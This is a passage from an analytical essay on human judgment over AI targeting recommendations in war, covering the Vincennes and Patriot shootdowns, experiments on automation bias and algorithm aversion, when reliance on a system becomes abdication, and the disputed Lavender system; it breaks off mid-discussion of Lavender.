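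Another study of bail was more favourable to the human judge. *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed a trial that randomly assigned whether a judge saw an algorithm's risk assessment. Seeing it did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate, and letting the algorithm decide alone would have made them less accurate. Results from other fields suggest that whether combining people and AI helps depends on which is better alone. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments and found that, on average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than people alone when people were better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

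These findings should worry a headquarters that counts the officer's power to override as a safeguard. Experienced professionals can mostly make things worse by overriding, and their confidence doesn't show which of them are in the tenth who help. But the 90 per cent figure shouldn't be carried over to targeting. A bail judge may learn things at a hearing that the algorithm doesn't have, while an officer often sees only what the system shows her. Court records also show whether released defendants came back, but hardly anyone checks a target that an officer refused.

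The biggest difference is in how much harm a mistaken override does. Suppose an officer refuses 100 strikes and 80 of the targets were genuine. On the earlier scale, with a wrong strike at −7, carrying out all 100 would have scored 80 − 140 = −60, so she was right to refuse them, even though only 20 of the targets were wrong. To justify striking targets the system has marked "do not strike", she would need to be right far more often, because those mistakes kill civilians.

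### The Vincennes

Writers on automation often cite the American cruiser Vincennes, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988 and killed about 290 people. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system that tracks aircraft by radar and helps the crew direct missiles at them. Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026) write in *What is Human in Judgment?* that Aegis correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner and that the crew rejected that identification.

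The official inquiry, the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), contradicts this account. Aegis could not identify aircraft types, and its radar operators could not tell a large aircraft from a small one. One of them had labelled the airliner's track "unknown-assumed enemy" when it left the coast. The system did have useful data showing that the aircraft was climbing steadily and that its transponder, a device that answers radio queries with a code, was sending only a kind of code used by civilian aircraft. Military aircraft can also send that kind of code, so it did not prove that this was an airliner.

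The crew reached a different conclusion. A separate indicator briefly showed a military code that they associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, and its operator announced an F-14. The indicator did not follow the aircraft automatically, and he had left it pointing near the airfield at Bandar Abbas, which military aircraft shared with airliners, so it may well have picked up a plane on the ground. As the aircraft came within 15 miles, another operator began calling out that it was descending, although his own console would have shown it climbing. The captain's adviser on air threats could have checked the altitude on his console but passed the report on without doing so. "I had no reason to doubt them," he told the inquiry. The captain was watching a large screen that could not display altitude, and most of his attention was on a gun battle with Iranian boats.

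He showed some restraint. When his adviser asked to fire at 20 miles, he held off because the ship had detected none of the radar emissions that would help confirm a fighter. He fired when the aircraft was about 10 miles away, and the inquiry concluded that he might not have if he had relied on the system's data alone. His superiors disagreed about how much the altitude mattered. General George Crist, who ran Central Command, thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it probably wasn't decisive, since an aircraft at that height could still have attacked. Crowe himself had initially announced that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

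Aegis had made no recommendation for the crew to override. The crew stopped keeping track of the data and followed each other, and no one seems to have considered the altitude reading and rejected it. The false report of a descent was a clear mistake in Raz's sense, because one glance at the adviser's console would have exposed it.

### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March 2003, an American Patriot air defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the system mistook the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and displayed it as heading straight for the battery. The Patriot operators had about a minute to respond. They had been trained to react quickly, engage early and trust the system,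 and they fired. According to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), American investigators found that the operators had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within their rules.

The software had matched the Tornado's flight path to criteria broad enough to cover anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, rather than just the ones Iraq was known to have. The battery also queried the aircraft's transponder and got no answer. The missing answer was already one of the criteria for the classification, so it was not independent confirmation, though it may have looked like it. It was also weak evidence, because the transponder had almost certainly failed without the crew knowing, and the battery had not loaded one of the sets of codes that all coalition aircraft used.

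Eleven days later, Patriot missiles brought down an American F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. According to a Washington Post report in the AI Incident Database, two Patriot batteries and a command centre had all misidentified the jet as a missile.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks and not this war. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and Patriots shot down only one aircraft for every 20,000 or so. But Patriot crews engaged just nine enemy ballistic missiles, so the two friendly aircraft made 2 of 11 engagements mistakes. This is the base-rate problem again, since there were very few enemies in the sky. The board recommended giving operators more control, but they would have needed retraining to use it. Some of their skills in following the wider air picture had decayed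 because they had concentrated on ballistic missiles for twelve years, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003).

If the Vincennes crew had relied more on their system's data, 290 people might have lived, but the Patriot crew relied on theirs and killed two allies. A general instruction to trust the machine more, or less, would therefore have helped in one case and done nothing or made things worse in the other. Getting one more piece of information before firing would have been more useful in both cases. The Vincennes crew could have checked the altitude on a console, and the Patriot crew could have watched the Tornado's flight for a few more seconds, since the British inquiry found that the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

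### What a real power to refuse needs

An officer with a "refuse" button does not necessarily have the power to refuse. These cases suggest that she needs four other things:

- enough time to check something and act on the answer
- a source of information that the system did not supply
- permission to refuse without being penalised for it
- a rule for what happens if she is still in doubt when the time runs out

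The time an officer needs depends on what she has to check. Reading an altitude takes a second or two, so even the captain of the Vincennes had time to have someone do it, though General Crist estimated his final window at under a minute. But if a second analyst needs four minutes to look at a van, an officer with a ninety-second window can't get that check, even if she has the right to ask for it.

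Outside information also has to reach the operator. The Patriot crew could contact their battalion only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery, because their own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The British inquiry thought that with a wider picture they would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder. In 1988 the captain of the frigate Sides, about 18 miles from the Vincennes, judged the aircraft no threat, and some of his crew took it for a civilian flight. One of them recalled that he and a colleague had told the Sides's tactical officer, who did not recall hearing it. Although the Vincennes had just taken tactical control of the Sides, the Vincennes's crew still took the aircraft for an F-14 and fired on it.

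Permission to override the system depends on how people who wrongly hold fire are treated compared with people who wrongly fire. After an Iraqi aircraft hit the American frigate Stark in 1987, the Navy stressed to its captains that they did not have to be shot at before responding. The inquiry lists the Stark among the reasons the Vincennes fired. It recommended no discipline for anyone, and the Pentagon withdrew the one mild letter of censure that General Crist had issued. That may have been fair to the people involved, but other officers will have drawn conclusions about which mistake is safer for their careers. A headquarters teaches the same lesson on a smaller scale when it makes officers explain refusals but never approvals. It could ask for a sentence of explanation for both.

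The last condition matters most when the first three fail. On the Vincennes, an unidentified aircraft coming from Iran was "assumed enemy" until something showed otherwise, and nothing did in time. The law sets the opposite default for a person who may be a civilian. A targeting system could apply that default too, letting a strike lapse if nobody has resolved the doubt by the end of the window. Admiral Crowe argued that a captain cannot clear up every ambiguity and also protect his ship. His argument is strong for a crew who think something is about to hit them, but much weaker for a distant officer working through a list of targets. However, people within range of a launcher on that list could make the same argument for themselves.

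### Seeing the machine's answer first

Even with all four conditions in place, an officer's second look can lose value if she sees the system's recommendation before she forms a view. In the example of the 1,000 flags, her second look helped because her errors were independent of the system's. She doubted 340 flags, and wrong strikes fell from 100 to 30. Suppose that seeing the flag first makes her drop half of her doubts, the sound and the unsound alike. She then holds fire on 170 vehicles and strikes 830, and 65 of the strikes are wrong. The doubts she still voices are right as often as before, but her approval is less reliable, because nearly 8 per cent of the strikes she approves are mistakes instead of 4.5 per cent.

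The Vincennes shows that this can happen even when nobody is lazy. Once the crew had heard "F-14", an aircraft that ignored radio warnings and kept coming looked like a fighter. The doctors who advised the inquiry suggested that the operator who reported the descent had unconsciously fitted the data to the scenario he expected. Three other people on watch supported him, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had reached that view independently. One officer did call out "possible" commercial aircraft. The captain raised his hand to acknowledge this, but the aircraft's identification as a fighter did not change.

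One remedy is to have the officer record her own view before seeing the system's assessment, as Kahn and colleagues did with West Point cadets who had to identify aircraft. This is awkward with a targeting system because she usually looks at a vehicle only after the system has flagged it. A headquarters could show her the images without labels or scores, mixed with images of vehicles the system has not flagged, and reveal the system's assessment afterwards. It could also include a few old flags that it knows are wrong and count how many she catches. Neither is practical in the last ninety seconds before a strike, but an analyst could assess the unlabelled images when the target first goes on the list. The officer could then compare the analyst's independent assessment with the system's.

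### The Australian procedures

The Cove's article about the commander with ninety seconds proposes several draft procedures for units to try out and adapt. One of them, the flag on recommendations from recently updated or otherwise doubtful models, would not stop a strike. Three others would add a step before the commander authorises it. The first is the spoken confidence check, in which the operator reads out the recommendation's details and the commander acknowledges them. The second requires another person's authority for riskier strikes, such as those with a high estimate of civilian harm or a recommendation from a partner's system. The third is a script of five questions for the legal officer:

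1. Is the target lawful on the verification the unit holds independently of the AI?
2. Is the strike proportionate, given the estimate of collateral damage?
3. Where did the data come from, and do any warnings apply to it or to the model?
4. Do Australian rules of engagement authorise the strike, whichever country's standard is built into the software?
5. What else would you want to know if there were another ten seconds?

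Measured against the four conditions, the proposals come out like this:

| Procedure | Time | Outside source | Permission | Rule for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken check | Uses a few seconds | None | No change | None |
| Second authority | Adds a delay, up to a limit the unit sets | Only if that person has other information | Some, since two people share the refusal | None |
| Legal script | Must fit into thirty seconds | Asks whether there is one | Some, since a lawyer's doubt gives cover | None |

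The spoken check could reveal that the model is a new version or that nobody knows where its data came from, which is worth a few seconds. But everything the operator reads out describes the system's own work, so if the label on the van is wrong, reading it aloud doesn't make the error easier to notice.

A second person's approval adds little protection if that person sees the same screen as the first or relies on the first person's description of it. The captain of the Vincennes asked the task force commander to agree to his engaging the aircraft, and the commander agreed, provided the ship warned it first. The commander had no usable live data link, so he could not check the ship's report that an F-14 was approaching. In the F/A-18 case, three separate posts made the same mistake. The Cove leaves each unit to decide who the second person should be and how long the delay may last. A unit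 would do well to choose someone who can see different information, such as the live video or a partner's tracks.

The legal script is the best of the three. Its fourth question is close to the one the commander had to make up at 0247, and its first concerns independent verification, which the Patriot crew lacked. But the legal officer had only thirty seconds, or six for each question and its answer, and proportionality alone can take a staff much longer than that. The fifth question is a clever way to bring out an unspoken doubt, but it helps only if someone is then allowed to take the ten seconds. The script also doesn't specify what happens if the answer to the first question is no. A unit could add a rule that a strike without independent verification must wait, unless waiting would leave people exposed to an imminent attack.

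None of the three gives the commander clear permission to refuse. The Cove appeals to her character instead, reminding readers that courage and integrity are core values of the Australian forces. An officer who needs courage to refuse presumably expects to suffer for it in some way. The article also proposes a review after each AI-derived strike, with a record of the model, its score and how the unit verified the target. If units kept the same record for strikes they refused, and sometimes kept watching the target to find out what it was, they could learn whether refusals were catching the system's mistakes and which officers were good at catching them.

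## How people respond to machine advice about killing

Most of the evidence on how people respond to machine advice about lethal force comes from simulations, and the results conflict. In some, people gave up correct judgments because a machine disagreed with them. In others, military participants trusted software less than human analysts, or almost ignored it. Researchers usually call these results automation bias (following automated advice more than its accuracy warrants) or algorithm aversion (rejecting it more than its accuracy warrants). Both definitions depend on how accurate the advice is, so researchers can't establish either just by counting how often people followed it.

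### Giving up a right answer

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues asked people to play the part of a drone operator and reminded them that mistakes could kill children. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, every one marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then came back without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed with the answer, and the participant answered again, then chose whether to fire a missile. The robot had introduced itself as fallible, but participants did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random, and nobody told them whether their own answers were right.

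The 135 participants in the first experiment reversed their answer in 58.3 per cent of cases where the robot disagreed. Their first answers were right 72.1 per cent of the time, but their final answers after a disagreement were right only 53.8 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Whether the robot stood in the room or appeared on a screen made no difference.

In the second experiment, 423 people did the task online. They reversed their answers in 67.3 per cent of disagreements with the machine, and their accuracy fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. People reversed slightly more often when the machine was a robot with a face and gestures, but they still did so in 65.1 per cent of disagreements when it only gave its verdict in a text box.

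The advice was worthless, so these people followed it far more than they should have. But changing their answers may have been reasonable given what they believed. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 and their own at 2.85. If those ratings had been correct, the track-record argument would have favoured switching. Their mistake was to rate the robot so highly with no evidence of how it had performed.

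Participants were selective about when they gave way to the robot. In the first experiment, those who kept their answer after a disagreement had initially been 66 per cent confident on average, compared with 49 per cent for those who reversed. In both experiments, people were less likely to reverse a correct answer than an incorrect one. They were also less likely to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the other way round, so they resisted the robot's advice more when it favoured killing.

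Holbrook and colleagues say they did not design the task to model real military targeting. Participants had to rely on their memory of a symbol, while an analyst can usually look at an image again.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, used a task closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from an aircraft's wing and tail shape whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. After five practice rounds, each person had to identify ten aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds they then received advice, which was right or wrong at random, from an adviser described as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The adviser was also described as having had "extensive testing and training" or as "still undergoing testing".

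People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. This is much lower than the rates for the robot, but it includes rounds in which the adviser agreed with the first answer and people had no reason to change it. If the adviser disagreed about half the time, as expected from random advice, people may have switched in up to 46 per cent of disagreements.

How often people switched their answers in response to AI advice also varied with their knowledge and experience of AI. The estimated rate was 20 per cent for those with the least background, rose to 25 per cent in the middle of the range, and fell to 16 per cent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about AI and that more knowledge corrects this. They may be right, but these rates count switches to both right and wrong answers, so they don't show who trusted the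 AI too much.

### Military participants

Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 West Point cadets in May 2025 and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who had been to university and were 25 or younger. They looked at the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. Across all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice in 3.9 per cent of rounds and the comparison group in 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the comparison group, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

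Cadets also paid more attention to testing than the comparison group, which hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. Cadets switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was described as still being tested, and it mattered little whether the adviser was human. This is somewhat encouraging for any headquarters that tells its officers how well a system has performed.

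Training may explain the cadets' better results, but the comparison can't establish that. The cadets knew more about AI than the public and scored 77 per cent in the practice rounds, compared with the public's 52 per cent. But once the researchers accounted for who was a cadet, neither AI background nor practice scores predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets had also volunteered, and they took the survey three years after the public did. Horowitz told Defense One that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now" (*West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds*, 2026).

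The study closest to real targeting is *Black Box Warfare* (Journal of Conflict Resolution, July 2026), which used a detailed replica of an AI targeting system in military use in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. One of the researchers describes the results in Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, especially when the strike was likely to harm many civilians. Giving participants more detailed information eliminated the difference. The abstract, reprinted in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), calls the result strong evidence of algorithm aversion and credits "explainable AI" features with reducing it.

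Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers assume officers will rubber-stamp a machine's recommendations, with little evidence that they do. He has a point, and he acknowledges that this is a single study with clear limitations. But a lower approval rate for the software's strikes than for the analysts' does not by itself show algorithm aversion. Suppose 90 per cent of the analysts' recommendations are right and officers approve 80 per cent of them, while only half of the software's are right and officers approve 70 per cent. These officers would trust the software less than the analysts but might still trust it far too much.

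More detailed explanations may help officers recognise the good recommendations, or they may just make all recommendations look better. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

An Australian experiment found neither bias towards machine advice nor aversion to it (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026, *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*). Trainee officers played a gunner with a remote-controlled weapon, covering colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. In short film clips, a stranger appeared and produced either a weapon or something harmless, such as a camera or a phone. Participants clicked a mouse if they wanted to shoot. Some clips carried labels like those from "vision AI", software that marks and names the objects on a screen. Some of the labels were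 wrong.

Fifty-four trainees watched 12 clips each, and the labels made no significant difference to their decisions. The researchers suspected that the footage was too clear for anyone to need a label, so they darkened and blurred it and tested another 27 trainees, but the labels still had no significant effect. With clear footage of an armed man in uniform, the estimated chance of a correct decision was about 94 per cent whether the label was right or wrong.

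What the man was holding mattered far more. If he had a camera instead of a rifle and the label was wrong, the estimated chance of a correct decision fell to 32 per cent, and to 20 per cent in the blurred footage, meaning most participants would have shot him. The researchers attributed this to the camera's unusual shape. A correct label should have been most useful here, but their model estimates a single average effect for labels across objects, so it could miss a benefit confined to cameras. The second group was also small enough that the study could have missed a moderate effect.

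In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest two explanations for the result. The briefing had warned participants that the labels might be wrong, and people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar technology.

### Advice about whose lives to risk

In all these tasks, participants had to recognise something or approve a strike. Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) tested advice on a moral question in *Robots in the moral loop*. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked through command exercises, 41 with a humanoid robot as adviser and 21 with a human adviser. They then faced an imaginary war with five options. Sacrificing all the soldiers to save all the civilians would kill about six million people, and the reverse would kill about four million. The other three were compromises.

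Each cadet chose an option, and then an adviser, either a robot or a person, recommended minimising total deaths, which meant letting more civilians die. Forty-eight per cent of the cadets changed their answer, and the rate was almost the same for both kinds of adviser. The adviser then recommended minimising civilian deaths instead, and 93 per cent of those who had changed their answer changed it again. About a third of all the cadets ended up more protective of civilians than they had been at the start.

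Cadets rarely said they were simply doing what the adviser told them, an explanation that never exceeded 8 per cent of responses. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." They mostly gave reasons of their own, such as the lower total number of deaths or soldiers having signed up to fight.

A cadet who changes her mind because the adviser has drawn her attention to two million lives may have been persuaded, which isn't deference. She may also have followed the adviser and found a reason afterwards, and this is hard to rule out because most of these cadets changed back so easily. No group answered three times without advice, so some of the changes may have come from being asked again. Since the question had no agreed right answer, the results can't show whether the cadets relied on the adviser too much.

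### Why the results differ

Differences in what participants could see for themselves probably explain much of the conflicting results. The people who deferred to the robot were trying to remember a symbol they had seen for under a second, whereas the Australian trainees could watch the man raise his rifle. Within the experiments, less confident people also reversed their decisions more often, and in the nine-country survey people switched more in the harder rounds and less if they had done well in practice. An officer looking at a ranked list compiled from intercepts she has never heard is in some ways more like the people with the robot than the Australian trainees.

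The Israeli study compared trust in software with trust in human officers, while the robot experiments had no human adviser. Both results could be true of the same officer, who might defer to software often and to other people even more often.

Training may matter too, but only the West Point comparison addresses it directly, and that comparison can't separate training from other differences between cadets and the public. Warnings alone don't explain much, because most people followed the robot even though it told them it was fallible.

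None of the experiments tested how people work with a system that is nearly always right. In the aircraft and robot tasks, the advice was random and so wrong about half the time, and no army would knowingly issue a system that unreliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier research, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An officer whose system has been right 200 times in a row may therefore be worse at catching its next mistake than any of these participants were.

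The effect of real stakes is hard to predict. Israeli personnel were more wary of the software when more civilians might die, which suggests that real deaths would make officers even more careful. But refusing a strike can also be dangerous, and standing orders could matter more than an officer's psychology. Kahn and colleagues point out that if procedures tell staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the organisation is at fault, rather than the operator's bias.

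People are probably more likely to accept a machine's advice when they are tired or rushed, but these studies provide little evidence about either condition. The West Point survey took a median of 12 minutes. Participants in the robot experiment had no time limit. The harder aircraft rounds combined a shorter time limit with hidden features, so it is impossible to tell how much the time limit mattered. Israeli officers reportedly approved targets in Gaza within seconds, a pace that none of the experiments tested.

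### What a rate of agreement can show

An officer who approved 82 per cent of a system's verdicts on vehicles may not have deferred to it at all. If she and the system are each right 90 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, they will agree on about 82 vehicles in 100 even if she never sees its answers. Both will be right in 81 cases and wrong in one.

How often an officer agrees with a targeting system doesn't show whether she is exercising judgment. Following the system on good evidence can be her own decision, even if she agrees with it most of the time, and she could refuse every fifth recommendation without reading it.

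How often people follow a system is less informative than whether they follow it more when it is right than when it is wrong. If two officers each receive 100 strike recommendations, 80 correct and 20 mistaken, and both approve 80, one may have approved only the correct ones while the other approved some of the mistaken ones.

| | Correct recommendations approved | Mistaken recommendations approved | Total approved |
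|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 76 of 80 (95%) | 4 of 20 (20%) | 80 |
| Officer B | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80 |

A and B agree with recommendations equally often, but only A distinguishes good ones from bad ones. A's approval rate is 75 percentage points higher for good recommendations than for bad ones, while B's is the same for both.

The gap has to be read alongside the rates themselves, because it is zero both for someone who follows every recommendation and for someone who ignores them all. Following every recommendation can be reasonable when the system is very reliable, so a zero gap doesn't prove that relying on the system was a bad decision.

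Researchers also need to record each person's answer before showing them the advice, to tell whether people followed the advice or already agreed with it. They can then look only at cases where the person initially disagreed with the system, and compare how often people switch to its answer when it is right and when it is wrong.

Kahn and colleagues sort the easier rounds into four categories, according to whether the AI was right and whether the participant switched to its answer. They report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and the public in 45.1 per cent, and conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups.

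That conclusion looks doubtful, because the count seems to include people who were right to begin with. The cadets completed 516 rounds, and the AI was presumably right in about 258 of them. The researchers count 229 rejections of correct advice, which would be a rejection rate of 89 per cent. For that to be true, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer in at least 229 of the 258 rounds, which is hard to believe when they had scored 77 per cent in practice. More likely, many had already given the right answer and had nothing to change when the AI confirmed it. The finding that cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public doesn't depend on this count.

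Horowitz and Kahn give a partial version of the measure in an appendix, which compares switches that corrected a mistake with switches that introduced one. Among people with little confidence in their own ability, the share of these switches that were corrections rose from about half to nearly 70 per cent as background in AI increased. This share is better evidence than the overall switching curve that knowing about AI helps, but it also depends on how often people were initially wrong.

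Holbrook and colleagues report that people in the robot experiments were less likely to reverse a right answer than a wrong one, but don't give the two rates. If people's first answers were as accurate when the robot disagreed as they were overall, the averages for the first experiment imply that people followed the robot about 72 per cent of the time when it was right and 53 per cent when it was wrong. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 62 per cent when the robot was right and 70 per cent when it was wrong, which contradicts the reported finding, so the averages don't show how large the gap was.

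Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues compare decisions under right and wrong labels and find almost no difference, because participants mostly ignored the labels. Shereshevsky reports approvals by the source of the information, not by whether the recommendation was right. The Israeli experiments had the most realistic system and the largest military sample, so they would be a good place to add that comparison by including some recommendations that the researchers know are wrong.

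## What makes reliance an abdication

An officer who approves two hundred recommendations in a row may have good reason to trust the system, or she may have stopped deciding anything. Her approval rate doesn't show which. Abdication means giving up a judgment one was bound to exercise, and critics who accuse officers of it have at least four different failings in mind:

- Deliberation: she did not think about this particular target.
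- Grounds: she had no adequate reason to rely on the system for the question she let it answer.
- Refusal: she could not in practice have said no.
- Ownership: she disclaims responsibility for the result, for instance by saying that the system chose the target.

An officer can fail in one of these ways and not in the others, so the four accounts often disagree about who has abdicated.

### Delegation, obedience and negligence

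A commander who delegates hands over part of the work, but she must still choose who or what does it, set the terms and answer for the result. In *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, a chapter on command and AI, Filler argues that commanders fail ethically when they let a recommendation replace their judgment instead of informing it. He cites the scholar Toni Erskine, who says that treating a system's outputs as authoritative is abdication, not delegation.

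This line seems slightly too strict. On Raz's theory, an officer may let a system's verdict replace her own opinion about what a vehicle is if she has good reason to think she will make fewer mistakes that way. She has then used her judgment to decide which source to rely on and for which questions. Filler's description fits better when she never made that decision, or when she lets a verdict about the vehicle also settle whether to kill the people beside it.

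Obedience means doing what someone with authority directs. A gunner who fires at the coordinates he is given obeys an order, and he hasn't abdicated anything if judging the target was someone else's job. An officer can't obey a targeting system in this sense, because it issues no orders.

A negligent officer exercises her judgment, but carelessly. She might misread the date on an image and compare a van with it, thinking it was taken that morning. An officer who approves the strike without looking at the image, because nobody ever looks, has abdicated her judgment. Negligence can kill as many people as abdication, but the remedies differ. Better training or a larger date stamp might help the first officer, but a larger date stamp wouldn't help the second because she doesn't look at the image.

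### Five test cases

All five officers below sincerely accept responsibility for their strikes. The ownership account therefore implies that none of them abdicated their judgment, which is already a reason to doubt the account.

The first officer approves strikes on rocket launchers in open desert, a task on which testers have checked the system thoroughly. Her headquarters lets her use it only there, only with images less than an hour old, and only if nobody except the crew is nearby. She spends ten seconds confirming that these limits hold before she approves a strike. On the deliberation account, she has abdicated her judgment, because she hardly deliberates about the target. That seems wrong, because her headquarters has already excluded the cases that would need more thought. She also knows why she is striking: the launcher is there and its crew can fire it. She would stop if a family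 appeared in the image.

Another officer reads every file in full before approving it. Her superiors would accept a refusal, and the system has a decent record. Under the deliberation, grounds and refusal accounts, she has not abdicated. But this looks like abdication, because she would have approved whatever the file contained, and so her reading has no effect on what happens to the people in it. She differs from an officer who has never refused because every file so far has been convincing, but who would refuse a bad one. A headquarters can tell the two apart by slipping in a few bad files.

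The third officer follows a system nobody has tested, and the target is what the system indicated. She is at fault only under the grounds account, and that verdict is right because she took the same risk with the people in the building as she would have if the system had been wrong. The correct strike is also weak evidence that the system is reliable. If she had thought it equally likely that the system was right 95 per cent of the time or 50 per cent, one correct strike should raise her confidence in the higher figure only to about 66 per cent. But the grounds account does not clearly distinguish negligence from abdication. She was negligent if she asked about testing and misunderstood the answer, but if she never asked, she gave up the decision about whether to rely on the system.

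In the fourth case, a commander decided in January which strikes her staff could approve with the system's help, and on what conditions. She is asleep when they carry one out in June. She did not deliberate about the target and could not have refused it, so she has abdicated her judgment under two of the accounts. Filler disagrees, comparing such commanders to a ship's captain, who remains responsible while she sleeps. The US Navy will relieve a captain of command for a negligent collision that happened while she was asleep. He thinks that a commander who authorises even an autonomous system to engage certain targets within set limits has only delegated execution, as long as the system stays within those limits.

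Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, gives a reason to resist this. The law calls for judgments that depend on the circumstances of each attack, and a commander can't foresee all those circumstances months in advance. The objection is serious for an autonomous weapon, but with decision support the commander can delegate those judgments to the officer on duty, who is able to make them. Her conditions can still go out of date. If the supplier has replaced the model since January and the fighting has moved into a town, her original grounds no longer cover what her staff are doing. If she made no arrangement to hear about such changes, her delegation has become an abdication, even though she has done nothing new.

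The last officer has orders to approve 50 targets a night. She examines each target on a list of 60 and finds 35 convincing. She can refuse any target, but no more than ten in total, so she must approve at least 15 that she doubts. The refusal account explains the problem best, but it is less good at assigning blame, because the person who set the quota took most of the judgment away from her. She still has some, since she could approve only the 35 and accept the consequences. If she approves 15 more to avoid a reprimand, she shares in the abdication.

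| Case | Deliberation account | Grounds account | Refusal account | More plausible verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief checks, tested system, firm limits | Abdication | Cleared | Cleared | Legitimate reliance |
| Reads everything, would never refuse | Cleared | Cleared | Cleared | Abdication |
| Untested system, correct result | Cleared | Abdication | Cleared | Abdication, or negligence if she asked |
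| Conditions set in advance, commander absent | Abdication | Cleared while the conditions hold | Abdication | Delegation while the conditions hold |
| Quota | Cleared | Cleared | Abdication | Abdication, mostly by whoever set the quota |

### An account that fits the cases

None of the four accounts fits all five cases, but parts of two can be combined. An officer abdicates when she lets a system settle a question she was obliged to judge herself, and either she lacks adequate grounds for doing so or nothing she could have learned would have changed her decision. The last condition covers both an officer who would never refuse and one who can't because of a quota.

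The refusal account is too demanding on its own. Suppose an officer examined a target, found it lawful and approved it for that reason, but a superior would have overruled any refusal. She could not have prevented the strike, but the judgment was still hers. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt made a similar argument in 1969 about moral responsibility in general. Whether the officer abdicated her judgment depends on whether she would have refused if the evidence had been bad, even if the superior would then have overruled her.

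Deliberation about the individual target still matters for any question that neither a tested source nor a rule made in advance can settle. Whether the expected harm is excessive is usually such a question. The officer in the desert could skip this deliberation because her limits ruled out civilian harm, but she couldn't skip it in a city.

Ownership is better understood as something an officer owes after the decision. An officer who approves a target list unread has abdicated her judgment even if she then announces that she takes full responsibility, while one who judges a target carefully may still lie later about her part in it.

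### Two accounts of Lavender

The most disputed real case is Lavender, the Israeli system that marks people in Gaza as suspected members of armed groups. Abraham (2024), in *Lavender*, an investigation for +972 Magazine and Local Call, drew on six Israeli intelligence officers, who said the army relied on the system almost completely in the first weeks of the war, when it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Officers had sweeping approval to adopt its lists without having to examine the intelligence behind them. One source normally spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, only to check that the person was male. Officers knew that the system made what the army regarded as errors in about 10 per cent of cases. The army usually struck these men at home, often at night with their families present, because they were easiest to find there.

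The Israeli military rejects this account. It told The Guardian that it uses no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied that the database is a list of people whom officers may attack. According to the IDF, analysts must examine each target independently, and commanders must assess the military advantage and expected civilian harm of each strike.

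The argument revived in September 2026, when the documentary *NAZA* (Abraham and Szor, 2026) used testimony from Israeli personnel to present the killing of civilians as calculated and intentional. The title is the army's shorthand for collateral damage. The military responded with a document accusing the film of giving a "distorted, misleading and disingenuous picture" of its targeting (quoted in Kampmark, 2026, *The language of extermination*). Outsiders can't fully check either side's claims without access to the army's systems, as RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out.

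### If the officers' account is right

At 20 seconds each, one person could have gone through all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. But short checks don't prove abdication, as the officer in the desert shows. The people who relied on Lavender also had some grounds for doing so. According to Ynetnews, an intelligence unit checked a random sample of the system's predictions and concluded that it was 90 per cent accurate, and the army then approved its extensive use.

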